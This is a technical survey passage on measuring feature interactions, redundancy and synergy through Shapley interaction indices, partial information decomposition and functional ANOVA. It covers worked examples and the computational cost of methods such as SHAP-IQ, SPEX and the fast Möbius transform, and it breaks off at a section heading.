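"Redundancy" can refer to the function or to the data. Two inputs are functionally redundant if either is enough to produce the output, as in OR. They are statistically redundant if they carry the same information, as two copies of a measurement do. Inputs can have either property without the other.

The table compares two dividends for fair-bit inputs. The prediction dividend is computed for the output at (1,1) with a zero baseline, and the information dividend is computed from the inputs' mutual information with the output.

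| Function and inputs | Prediction dividend | Information dividend |
|---|---|---|
| OR, independent bits | −1 | +0.189 |
| AND, independent bits | +1 | +0.189 |
| Sum, identical bits | 0 | −1 |
| AND, identical bits | +1 | −1 |
| OR, identical bits | −1 | −1 |

OR of independent bits has a negative prediction dividend because the inputs are substitutes. Its information dividend is positive because each bit alone gives 0.311 bits about the output and the two together give 0.811, more than the sum. If one input is 0, we still need the other to know the output. BROJA splits the 0.811 bits into 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. AND gives the same information values, since swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output turns AND into OR.

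Both dividends depend on the function, but only the information dividend also depends on how often the inputs agree. A negative interaction between two words in a sentence shows that the words act as substitutes at that input, but not whether they tend to appear together.

When the dividend is computed from explained variance, changing only the data distribution can reverse its sign. Let the output be 8 when at least one of two fair bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the bits are independent, each alone explains a variance of 4 and together they explain 12, so the dividend is +4. If they agree 75% of the time, the case König and colleagues analyze, each alone explains 9 and together they explain 15, so the dividend is −3. In their decomposition, this −3 is the sum of +3 from the OR function's pure interaction and −6 from the dependence between the bits.

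### Using more than the totals

Ordinary SHAP values, which are Shapley values for a model's predictions, also vary from one observation to the next, and this variation contains more information than the total for each subset. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, collect a feature's SHAP values over all observations into a vector **p**ᵢ. They do the same for the interaction scores of features i and j, which form the vector **p**ᵢⱼ. They then divide **p**ᵢ into three perpendicular parts:

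1. The synergy vector is the projection of **p**ᵢ onto **p**ᵢⱼ. What remains of **p**ᵢ is the autonomy vector **a**ᵢⱼ.
2. The redundancy vector is the projection of **a**ᵢⱼ onto **a**ⱼᵢ, the autonomy vector of the other feature.
3. The independence vector is the rest.

Dividing each squared length by that of **p**ᵢ gives three percentages that add up to 100%. Main effects and interaction vectors can overlap, so Ittner and colleagues first remove each interaction vector's projection onto the main effects.

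They tested the method on 1,000 observations with five features and the function

$$\sin(2\pi x_1)\,\sin\Bigl(2\pi\,\tfrac{x_2+x_3}{2}\Bigr)+x_4+x_5,$$

where x₃ is an exact copy of x₂. The method gave x₂ and x₃ a redundancy of 100% with each other and found x₄ and x₅ fully independent of everything else. The synergy of x₁ with x₂ was 100%, but that of x₂ with x₁ was only 79%. Ittner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that x₃ limits how much x₂ can contribute.

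This test is easy because its features are either exact copies or independent. The definitions also square the projections, which discards their sign. For OR of independent fair bits with marginal masking, the method gives 20% synergy, no redundancy and 80% independence. AND gives the same percentages, so the method cannot distinguish substitutes from complements.

The redundancy percentage also doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation. For the sum of two Gaussian features, marginal masking gives a redundancy of 25% whether their correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. When it is −0.5, each feature alone explains a variance of 0.25 and both together explain 1, which is more than the sum of what they explain separately. "Redundancy" in this method is the squared correlation between the features' contributions.

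Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use two numbers for each set of features S. Let f_S be the functional ANOVA term of S under conditional masking. The two numbers are its variance, V_S = Var(f_S), and its covariance with the model's output, C_S = Cov(F, f_S). When V_S is positive, Enouen and Liu classify the interaction as synergy if C_S is positive and as redundancy if C_S is negative.

The covariance turns out to be the same dividend again. The term f_S is an alternating sum of the conditional averages F_T, and the covariance of F with F_T equals the variance of F_T. Therefore

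$$C_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathrm{Var}(F_T),$$

which is the dividend of explained variance. Enouen and Liu themselves warn that the covariance conflates synergy and redundancy. In König and colleagues' correlated system, V is 3.75 and C is 0, so the pair falls into neither category. In their uncorrelated system both numbers are 0. The variance thus reveals that something happens between the correlated features, but not how much of it is interaction. The variance can be positive even for a purely additive model, as with the sum of two correlated Gaussian features.

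Enouen and Liu also suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they argue, SHAP values are generally trustworthy. But that sum passes the check, because an additive model reproduces it perfectly, even though the pair has a nonzero term. The check is more useful for finding pure interactions, which an additive model cannot reproduce. König and colleagues measure the same gap between the additive model and the original.

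Another approach keeps a whole distribution for each set of features instead of one total. In *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, Mages and Rohner (2024) study how individuals' attributes account for inequality between them. In one example, four battery-powered devices use 0.01, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 of their battery capacity. The first is type A and the others are type B, and their distances from the network's root are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

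If we replace each device's consumption with the average for its type, the Pietra index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0.15. Averaging by distance gives 0.30, as does averaging by both attributes. The dividend is therefore 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. This net score is enough here because the type adds nothing once we know the distance.

When each attribute adds something to the other, the individual and joint totals no longer determine the overlap. Mages and Rohner therefore represent each grouping by a region whose boundary is its Lorenz curve, which shows how unequally a quantity is distributed. These regions form a lattice, in which the greatest lower bound of two regions is their intersection and the least upper bound is the smallest convex region that contains both. The intersection describes what two groupings have in common. A cooperative game has no counterpart to it, because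 the game keeps only one number for each coalition, and two different pairs of regions can have the same individual and joint totals. To use the intersection this way, the analyst also has to choose to accept this ordering of distributions as the meaning of "in common".

### Hi-Fi and minimum mutual information

Hi-Fi, which Marlis Ontivero-Ortega and co-authors introduced in 2025, measures a feature's importance in different contexts. Van Santen and colleagues study a version based on mutual information. For a source X, let Φ(W) be the information that X adds about the target once we know the other sources in W. Hi-Fi defines

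$$U=\min_W\Phi(W),\qquad R=\Phi(\varnothing)-U,\qquad S=\max_W\Phi(W)-\Phi(\varnothing).$$

The unique part U is the least that X adds in any context. Redundancy R is the largest drop in X's contribution relative to using X alone, and synergy S is the largest increase.

Suppose the values of A, B and C in the running example are bits of information. A adds 2 bits alone, 0 after B, 5 after C and 0 after both, so U = 0, R = 2 and S = 3. These values show that A has both a substitute and a complement, which we could not tell from its Shapley value of 1.5.

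With only two sources, however, there is just one other context, and the formulas reduce to

$$R=\max(0,-m(12)),\qquad S=\max(0,m(12)).$$

Hi-Fi's redundancy and synergy cannot both be positive here, so the method only labels the dividend as one or the other by its sign. It gives zero redundancy and zero synergy for both the copy system and the shared-bit system.

Van Santen and colleagues use this to arrange the PID measures on a line. Let the overlap δ be the smaller of the redundancy and the synergy. For any two-source PID,

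$$\text{Red}=R+\delta,\qquad \text{Syn}=S+\delta,\qquad \text{Un}_i=U_i-\delta.$$

Increasing the overlap moves information from both unique parts into redundancy and synergy without changing v. If no part may be negative, δ can range from 0 to the smaller of U₁ and U₂. Hi-Fi is at the lower end of this range and MMI is at the upper end. The pairwise-reference PID, the dependency-constraint measure and BROJA lie between them, in that order from lowest to highest, though neighboring measures often coincide.

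For AND of two independent fair bits, the dividend is 0.189 and the overlap can be anything up to 0.311 bits.

| Measure | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, pairwise reference | 0 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, MMI | 0.311 | 0.500 |

The position on the line matters in practice. Van Santen and colleagues simulated about 600 systems in which two binary sources had additive effects on the log-odds of a binary target. MMI assigned more than 1% of the joint information to synergy in 86% of them, and in 46% it did so even though there was no net synergy. Of the MMI synergy, 68% was overlap, which another measure could set to zero without contradicting any of the mutual informations.

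MMI gives the highest synergy of any non-negative PID, although researchers sometimes treat it as a cautious choice for synergy. Hi-Fi gives low synergy and redundancy but high unique information. Suppose two sensors read the same bit, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each sensor alone gives 0.531 bits of information about it, and the two together give 0.742. Hi-Fi assigns 0.211 bits of unique information to each sensor, even though both readings have the same relation to the bit, while BROJA and MMI assign none.

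With more sources, Hi-Fi's numbers also do not always combine into one decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues generated random three-source systems and looked for a non-negative PID with zero overlap for every pair that Hi-Fi compares, where a pair can be one source against the other two combined. No such PID existed for 21% to 79% of them, depending on how they generated the systems. The numbers are still useful as bounds. R and S are the least redundancy and synergy that any non-negative PID can assign for the contexts where they occur, and U is the most unique information it can assign.

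The measured synergy also depends on how the contexts are searched. When the target is the XOR of three independent bits, checking every context gives each bit a synergy of 1. A greedy search, which adds one source at a time and continues only if that helps, gives 0 because adding any one other bit has no effect.

### Three-way XOR and the limits of pair scores

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that signed pair scores are the wrong kind of output. One example is the XOR of three independent fair bits, explained by replacing missing bits at random. The expected XOR output is 1/2 unless all three bits are available, so the dividends of all single bits and pairs are 0, and that of the triple is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the XOR output.

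According to their theorem, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives +1/4 or −1/4. They conclude that signed indices either erase the three-way effect or turn it into misleading pair scores. The zeros are correct only if the explanation includes sets of three. If the maximum order is 2, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap formulas add part of the triple's dividend to each pair's score, which becomes ±1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and ±1/4 for Faith-Shap.

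The example also contains no redundancy, since the three bits are independent and none is informative alone, so it cannot show that a score confuses redundancy with synergy. It shows that pair scores cannot faithfully describe a three-way effect, though a signed score for the triple can. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the theorem is "not a universal impossibility statement", although they make the broader claim in their abstract. The copy and shared-bit systems support that claim better.

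Their alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, applies Hi-Fi's formulas to a trained model. It replaces conditional information with the reduction in the model's loss when a feature becomes available. It fills in missing features with random background values, which avoids retraining the model. For the three-way XOR with squared loss, each bit gets U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

All three numbers are computed from the masked model's losses, which are a value function with the sign reversed. Two systems with the same loss for every subset therefore have the same profile, even though it contains three numbers instead of one. For example, if the loss is the remaining uncertainty about the target, every source in both the copy system and the shared-bit system gets U = 1, R = 0 and S = 0.

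For a pair of features, Aghilar and colleagues take the discrete derivative in every context. They report its largest positive value as synergy and the absolute value of its most negative value as redundancy. This preserves information that averaging loses. In the majority vote, for example, the Shapley interaction index averages a pair's derivatives of +1 and −1 to 0, while their method gives a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1.

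These extremes describe how the model responds to masking and don't show whether the features share information. They can also come from a rare context that hardly affects the average prediction. If every estimated loss is within ε of its true value, U can be off by up to 2ε, and R and S by up to 4ε. A search that doesn't cover every context can also overestimate U, because it may have skipped the least favorable one.

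In experiments with trained networks, Aghilar and colleagues report that their method retained up to 411 times as much interaction signal as signed pair scores on the three-way XOR. This ratio is hard to interpret because their theorem gives pair scores of size 1/4 and a synergy of 1/2, which differ only by a factor of two. Positive and negative pair scores may have canceled when averaged over inputs. In a more informative test, on data with eight continuous features, the estimates of uniqueness and pair synergy had correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 with the true roles.

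### When the net effect is enough

Signed scores remain useful for decisions that depend only on which features are available. Suppose we can pay for one sensor or two. In both the copy system and the shared-bit system, the second sensor adds 1 bit, so it is worth the same price. The information one source adds to another is always its unique information plus the synergy. This sum equals v(12) minus the other source's value, so separating the two parts would not change the decision.

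The sign is also more reliable than any particular PID. If the dividend is +0.189 bits, every non-negative PID must assign at least 0.189 bits to synergy, and if it is −0.189 bits, at least that much to redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues note that studies sometimes cite agreement among several PID measures as evidence of robustness. When the result is only whether redundancy or synergy dominates, the measures have to agree, because synergy minus redundancy is the same in all of them.

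In some systems, the net score determines both redundancy and synergy. This happens when one source alone carries no information about the target, as in XOR, or adds none to the other source, as with identical copies. The overlap must then be zero, so all non-negative PIDs are the same. For other systems, Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the largest possible overlap next to the net score. In the copy and shared-bit systems, the net score would be 0 and the largest possible overlap 1 bit, so readers would know that the zero might hide a full bit each of redundancy and synergy.

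Aghilar and colleagues criticize signed pairwise interaction but still call it "a useful projection". It is insufficient when some parts of the target matter more than others. Losing one source removes 1 bit of information about the target in both the shared-bit system and the copy system. But in the shared-bit system the remaining source still provides the shared bit, while in the copy system each source is the only one that can provide its bit, so someone who needs a particular bit has no backup.

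## What each decomposition costs to compute

Apart from a few artificial ones, the examples so far have had at most three features or sources, so eight evaluations of v were enough. A sentence of 50 words has about 10¹⁵ subsets. Whether a decomposition is feasible at that size depends on how much work it takes to evaluate v, invert it over the lattice, and estimate the probability distributions behind it. When a fixed baseline masks the inputs of a neural network, there is no distribution to estimate, and nearly all the computation goes into evaluating v. For PID, the main obstacle is the lattice when there are many sources and the distributions when the data are continuous.

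### All subsets

Computing the dividends of n features requires 2ⁿ evaluations. The inversion itself takes little compute by comparison, because a divide-and-conquer method similar to the fast Fourier transform needs only about n · 2ⁿ steps, as *Learning to Understand* notes. For each feature in turn, the method takes every set that contains the feature and subtracts from its current value the current value of the same set without that feature. In the running example, three passes turn v into the dividends.

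| Subset | v | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A, C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B, C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | −5 | −3 |

Computing each dividend separately, from its own alternating sum, would take 3ⁿ terms in total, or 3.5 billion for 20 features instead of 21 million. The table below assumes that one model evaluation takes 10 milliseconds.

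| Features | Evaluations of v | Time for the evaluations | Steps of the fast transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | 21 million |
| 50 | 1.1 · 10¹⁵ | 357,000 years | 5.6 · 10¹⁶ |

At a billion steps per second, the transform takes 0.02 seconds for 20 features and almost two years for 50. In both cases, the evaluations take longer than the transform.

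Computing only the dividends of small sets takes far fewer evaluations. A dividend depends only on the values of v on subsets of its own set, so 1,276 evaluations give every dividend of up to two features in a 50-word sentence. However, all of these evaluations use inputs with at least 48 words masked. An exact Shapley value requires evaluating every subset, because each one has a nonzero weight. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* that exact computation is NP-hard in general, even when v has a short description.

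### The lattice of antichains

The number of PID atoms grows much faster than the number of subsets.

| Sources | Mutual informations | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

The number of atoms in a partial information decomposition is two less than the Dedekind number, which counts all antichains of subsets of the sources, because two trivial antichains are excluded. Seven sources give about 2.4 trillion atoms.

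Software used to list the antichains, work out their order and solve for the atoms from the bottom up, which was practical for up to three sources. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, found a closed formula for the Möbius function that makes it unnecessary to build the lattice. They state it using complements of sets, but an equivalent version is easier to read. Let U(α) be the family of all sets of sources that contain at least one member of α. These are the sets that provide the information α describes. For α ≤ β,

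$$\mu(\alpha,\beta)=\begin{cases}(-1)^{|U(\alpha)\setminus U(\beta)|}&\text{if no set in }U(\alpha)\setminus U(\beta)\text{ contains another,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With three sources and β = {1}{23}, the sets 1, 12, 13, 23 and 123 provide the information in question. For α = {1}{2}, the set 2 also provides it, so the difference has one member and μ = −1. For α = {1}{2}{3}, the difference consists of 2 and 3, neither of which contains the other, so μ = +1. These signs match the earlier formula for this atom. If β = {1} and α = {1}{2}, the difference consists of 2 and 23, and μ is zero because 23 contains 2.

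The formula follows from Garrett Birkhoff's theorem that any finite distributive lattice is equivalent to a lattice of families like U(α), ordered by inclusion. If none of the extra sets contains another, we can add them in any order, so the part of the lattice between β and α has the same structure as a lattice of subsets, and its Möbius function has the same alternating signs. Otherwise, we must add some sets before others, and the Möbius function is zero.

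Jansma and colleagues computed the whole Möbius function for five sources in under an hour on a laptop. The function is the same for all data, so it only has to be computed once. Only about 0.5% of its entries are nonzero, so it fits in less than 400 kilobytes. They then decomposed the information that five frequency bands of brain activity give about a map of the brain's functional organization, and obtained all 7,579 atoms in under a minute. Integrated information decomposition had previously been limited to two sources and two targets. With four of each, it has 166² = 27,556 atoms, and they assembled its Möbius function from the one for four sources in less than 20 milliseconds.

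Six sources remain out of reach for a full decomposition. If the Möbius function is equally sparse there, storing it takes more than 400 gigabytes, and the redundancy measure also has to supply a value for each of the 7.8 million antichains. A single atom can still be feasible. The synergy of all n sources together depends only on the redundancies among sets of n − 1 sources:

$$\Pi(\{N\})=\sum_{W\subseteq N}(-1)^{|W|}\,I_\cap\bigl(\{N\setminus i: i\in W\}\bigr),$$

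where the term for the empty W is the total information. (The sign that Jansma and colleagues print is correct only for even n.) For six sources the sum has 64 terms. With the MMI measure it simplifies further, to the total information minus the most that any n − 1 sources provide, so seven mutual informations are enough.

### Sampling and regression

Fumagalli and colleagues avoid the exponential number of evaluations by sampling. Earlier methods drew random orders of arrival, and for the Shapley interaction index an order is useful for a pair only if its two features arrive directly after each other. With 14 features, this happens in one order out of seven. SHAP-IQ instead rewrites the index as a sum over all subsets T,

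$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|T\cap S|}\,w\bigl(|T\setminus S|\bigr)\,\bigl[v(T)-v(\text{none})\bigr],$$

where w is the weight that the index gives to a context of that size. The value v(T) does not depend on S, so one model call improves the estimates for all sets S at once. SHAP-IQ evaluates the smallest and largest subsets exhaustively and samples the rest.

The method assumes nothing about v, and its estimates are unbiased. The probability that an estimate from K samples is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many calls. A large σ² makes the estimates noisy, but this can be seen from the sample variance. The tests on real models used 14 features and up to 16,384 calls, which is the number of subsets of 14 features, so the largest number of calls was enough to compute the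 interactions exactly. The test with 30 features, which have about a billion subsets, used artificial functions with known interactions.

Regression is the main alternative. We can estimate Faith-Shap by solving its defining regression on a sample of the subsets. This was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the language model but less accurate on the artificial functions, and Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. They also thought the Shapley interaction index was unlikely to have a similar regression form, but a year later their group found one in KernelSHAP-IQ, which they proved for pairs and conjectured for larger sets.

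An ordinary regression needs at least as many model calls as it has unknown scores. With 100 features, there are 5,050 scores up to order 2 and 166,750 up to order 3. Pelegrina and colleagues fit such a truncated model to estimate Shapley values. They prove that, for maximum orders of 1, 2 and 3, suitable weights give the exact Shapley values when the regression includes all subsets, even if v has interactions above the maximum order. When the regression includes only a sample of the subsets, those interactions can distort the estimates. *Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) estimates the dividends themselves with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, although the number of dividends is exponential.

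### Trees

Decision trees allow exact computation because each prediction depends on few features. Suppose every path from root to leaf has at most d splits. A leaf contributes to the output only through the features on its path, so it can produce nonzero dividends for at most 2^d sets. A tree has at most 2^d leaves, so it has at most 4^d nonzero dividends, regardless of the number of features. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 5 has at most 102,400 nonzero dividends.

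TreeSHAP and its extension to interactions, TreeSHAP-IQ, use the paths to compute exact scores. The bound of 4^d is about a million per tree at depth 10. Both methods apply only to trees, but several of the newer approximation methods use trees as stand-ins for other models.

### Sparse recovery

If only a few dividends are nonzero, it should be possible to find them without evaluating every subset. *Learning to Understand* does this by combining many dividends into one measurement and then separating them. In the running example, suppose C is always available and only A and B vary. The values for ∅, A, B and AB are then 1, 6, 6 and 6, and their dividends are 1, 5, 5 and −5. The 5 for A is the sum of m(A) = 2 and m(AC) = 3, which can't be separated because C is present in every measurement. Each measured dividend is the sum of a bin of original dividends.

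When a bin contains only one nonzero dividend, we can identify its set by masking further features. The bin's total falls to zero if the masked feature belongs to the set and otherwise stays the same. The algorithm then subtracts the dividend from bins in other experiments, which may leave some of them with a single unknown dividend. It repeats these steps until no bin has exactly one unknown dividend.

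K nonzero dividends require about K bins, and identifying a set by masking one feature at a time takes n maskings, so the number of model calls is proportional to Kn. If no set has more than t features, masking several features at once reduces this to the order of Kt log n. The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed for finding infected soldiers by testing pooled blood samples.

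The guarantees assume that the nonzero dividends belong to randomly chosen sets and that all others are exactly zero. A version of the algorithm tolerates some noise, but the published abstract of *Learning to Understand* still describes the setting as idealized. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. They therefore look for sparse Fourier coefficients instead:

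$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

The formula averages over all subsets, whereas a dividend adds and subtracts values. The noise that gives a ten-feature dividend a standard deviation of 32 gives each Fourier coefficient one of only 1/32. Once we have the large Fourier coefficients, we can convert them to dividends or Shapley interaction indices without further model calls:

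$$m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}F(S).$$

The factor of 2^|T| brings some of the amplification back, so the recovered dividends of large sets are the least reliable.

SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code. Each mask changes the signs of the coefficients in a known way, so decoding the signs identifies which feature sets the coefficients belong to. The number of calls is about C · 2^b · t · log n. The experiments used C = 3 groups of masks, 2⁸ = 256 bins per group and t = 5 as a rough limit on the size of interactions. Going from 100 to 1,000 features increases the number of calls by only half. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the three-way interaction that SPEX ranked highest consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If v has many large coefficients,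 most bins contain several of them and the decoder cannot separate them.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls about tenfold. It masks words at random, trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from the masks, and extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on two of the datasets. The method assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large coefficient, its subsets do too. Butler and colleagues examined the largest coefficients for 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they removed one feature from a set with one of these coefficients, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

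This is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it seems. A single AND of five features has only one nonzero dividend, yet it would score 100% on this test because it has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset. Trees can also learn an isolated AND, so the method may work for more functions than the name of its assumption suggests. It has trouble with parity, though. When the output is the XOR of three features, no single split improves the prediction, so choosing one split at a time doesn't favor those features over irrelevant ones. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

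SPEX and ProxySPEX both measure accuracy by R² on uniformly random masks. With 512 words, about 95% of these masks keep between 234 and 278 words, so a high R² shows a good fit to the model's behavior on texts missing about half their words but guarantees little for the complete text. Shapley values give equal total weight to all context sizes, so this measure puts them at a disadvantage.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) corrects for errors in the proxy. It computes the proxy's indices exactly, then uses the sampled values to estimate the indices of the residual, which is v minus the proxy. By linearity, the two add up to the indices of v. The estimate is noisier when the proxy is poor, because the residual is larger.

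### Tensor networks

For molecules and other graphs, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) replaces the table of 2ⁿ values with a tensor network. Each node of the graph gets a small table, and neighboring tables share an index that runs over a few values. Multiplying the tables and summing over the shared indices gives the value of any subset. If every node has few neighbors, the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of nodes.

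The network also makes it easy to compute the expected derivative I_p(S) for any availability p. This is a polynomial in p of degree less than n, so its values at n distinct points determine it. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the exact Shapley interaction index of the surrogate.

The method assumes that distant nodes interact mainly through the nodes between them and that a few numbers per edge can represent this influence. Dense long-range interactions require larger tables, and more data cannot remove the errors caused by a network that is too small. An error of at most ε in the surrogate on every subset can become an error of up to 2^k · ε in the index of a set of k features. On small molecules, the cosine similarity with the exact scores was above 0.99 for single nodes and about 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs. For triples, it was 0.48 with uniform sampling and 0.91 when the sample included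 subsets that differ in neighboring nodes.

A method that makes few model calls can still be slow. Training the surrogate made a single explanation take 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks. The surrogate became faster only after more than 20 repeated queries on the same molecule.

The table compares the methods that use a trained model only through its outputs.

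| Method | Assumption about v | Model calls per input | Most features tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | None | Up to 16,384 | 14, or 30 for artificial functions |
| Faith-Shap regression | None for the index itself, but enough calls for all scores | Up to 16,384 | 14, or 30 for artificial functions |
| SPEX | Few large Fourier coefficients, mostly for small sets | About 20,000 for 100 features | About 1,000 |
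| ProxySPEX | As for SPEX, with large coefficients for subsets too | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n | 512 |
| TN-SHAP-G | Local interactions along a graph | As few as 50 | 20 with an exact check |

Only methods that make strong assumptions scale far beyond 30 features, and at that size nobody can check their scores against exact values. The best available check is whether the scores predict the model's output on new masks.

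### Functional ANOVA

In functional ANOVA with marginal masking, each masked prediction F_S(x) is a mean over background data, so it takes one model call per background point. For ten features and 100 background points, decomposing one prediction takes 1,024 · 100 = 102,400 model calls, and decomposing the variance over 1,000 inputs takes about 102 million. If we want only the terms for single features and pairs, we need 56 averages per input instead of 1,024, because the recursion never uses larger sets.

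Conditional masking also requires an estimate of how the missing features are distributed given the available ones. There are 1,022 ways to split ten features into nonempty available and missing groups, each with its own conditional distribution. For Gaussian inputs, a matrix formula gives all of these distributions. Otherwise the analyst can train a generative model that fills in any set of missing features, or train a separate predictor for each of the 1,024 subsets. Each predictor estimates its F_S directly but has its own estimation error, and the alternating sums combine these errors. An error in the estimated conditional distribution changes the terms no matter how many times the model is called.

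Purification requires no model calls, because it starts from a model that already consists of tables. If each feature has 32 bins, a pair table has 1,024 cells. The 1,225 pairs of 50 features have 1.25 million cells, which a computer can process in a fraction of a second. Table size grows exponentially with the order of the interaction, so a five-way table would have 33.6 million cells.

For dependent inputs, the amount of computation also depends on the number of passes. For two fair bits, reducing the imbalance to a millionth takes 20 steps at a correlation of 0.5, about 130 at 0.9 and almost 1,400 at 0.99. Purification works on tables, which a neural network doesn't have, so we would first have to approximate the network with a model that has them, and purification cannot correct the error of that approximation.

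### Estimating information from data

PID values depend on probabilities that the analyst usually has to estimate. For five binary sources and a binary target, the joint distribution has only 64 cells, and the brain data that Jansma and colleagues converted to binary values had 8,000 samples. They also analysed music by Bach and Corelli, where the probabilities are much harder to estimate. Each chord has four voices with 13 possible states each, so two successive chords have 13⁸, or about 816 million, possible combinations. Most never occur in the data, and random coincidences then look like information. Jansma and colleagues reduced this bias by subtracting the average result for randomly shuffled chords.

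For continuous variables, which have no cells to count, mutual information can be computed from the covariances if the variables are Gaussian. Other methods estimate it from the distances between neighboring data points or with neural networks. In *DIPHINE*, Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) train one diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, to estimate all nine mutual informations between the present and future states of two parts of a system. They then use the MMI measure and Möbius inversion to compute the 16 atoms of integrated information decomposition. They also mention methods that use normalizing flows or copulas for ordinary PIDs with one target.

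Inversion passes estimation errors on to the atoms. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that, if the errors do not change which mutual information is smallest, each atom is a sum of mutual informations with coefficients of 0, 1 or −1. The sum has one nonzero term for the atom that is redundant in both the present and the future, and four or six for the atom that is synergistic in both. If all nine estimates had independent errors of equal size, the synergistic atom's error would be 2 to 2.4 times the redundant atom's.

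The gap was wider in tests on two-variable linear systems with 100,000 time points, where the average error was about 0.001 for the redundancy atom and 0.018 to 0.036 for the synergy atom. The mutual informations that enter the synergy were probably harder to estimate. When each part had ten dimensions, the average error of the mutual informations rose from about 0.01 to between 0.058 and 0.079. The nearest-neighbor method deteriorated sharply beyond three dimensions and had an error close to 1 at ten. These systems were Gaussian or transformed Gaussian, because exact answers are available for them. DIPHINE also handles only two parts, so it solves the problem of high dimensions but not of many sources.

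### Summaries that avoid the lattice

Some averages over the atoms can be computed without computing the atoms. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) defines two, the average degree of redundancy and the average degree of vulnerability. An atom's degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that provide its information. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose individual loss would remove that information, which are the sources that belong to every set in the antichain. For example, {1}{2} has a redundancy of 2 and a vulnerability of 0, and {123} has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 3. The antichain {12}{13}{23} has 0 for both, since no single source is sufficient and none is indispensable.

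Averaging over all atoms, with each atom weighted by its share of the total information, gives

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)},$$

where X stands for all sources together and X₋ᵢ for all except source i. The first formula holds because an atom is part of I(Xᵢ;Y) exactly when source i alone provides its information. The sum therefore counts each atom as many times as its degree of redundancy. If the values of A, B and C in the running example are bits of information, the average redundancy is 5/6 and the average vulnerability is 4/6.

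Computing the average redundancy and the average vulnerability requires 2n + 1 mutual informations in total, and both averages are the same for every PID. Because v determines them, they cannot distinguish the copy system from the shared-bit system. Both averages are 1 in each system.

Gutknecht and colleagues applied the method to layers with up to 2,048 units in a network that compresses and reconstructs face images. A full PID would be infeasible for layers this large. The method needs only a small number of mutual informations, but each can still be hard to estimate. The team rounded the activations to a few levels and computed the information from the training images. The vulnerability was close to zero in all the convolutional layers. With so many units and a limited number of images, nearly every image probably has its own activation pattern, so removing one unit would rarely make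 two patterns identical. The result may therefore reflect the size of the dataset as much as the robustness of the network.

The evidence is better for a small digit classifier with five units per layer. When Gutknecht and colleagues switched off one unit at a time, the resulting loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the unit's contribution to the vulnerability.

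## How far the methods disagree on the same model

Two explanations of one model can differ because they measure different things, because an estimate is noisy or because one of them is wrong. To tell which, we need experiments that change one choice at a time or use a known function. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to the masking rule and to how much of each interaction a score includes. The region of the data over which a method averages also matters. The experiments below cover dividends, Shapley interaction indices and functional ANOVA, but none includes partial information decomposition.

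For a single feature i, the pure effect v(i) − v(none) leaves out all interactions, while the full effect v(all features) − v(all features except i) includes every interaction that involves i.

### Changing the index

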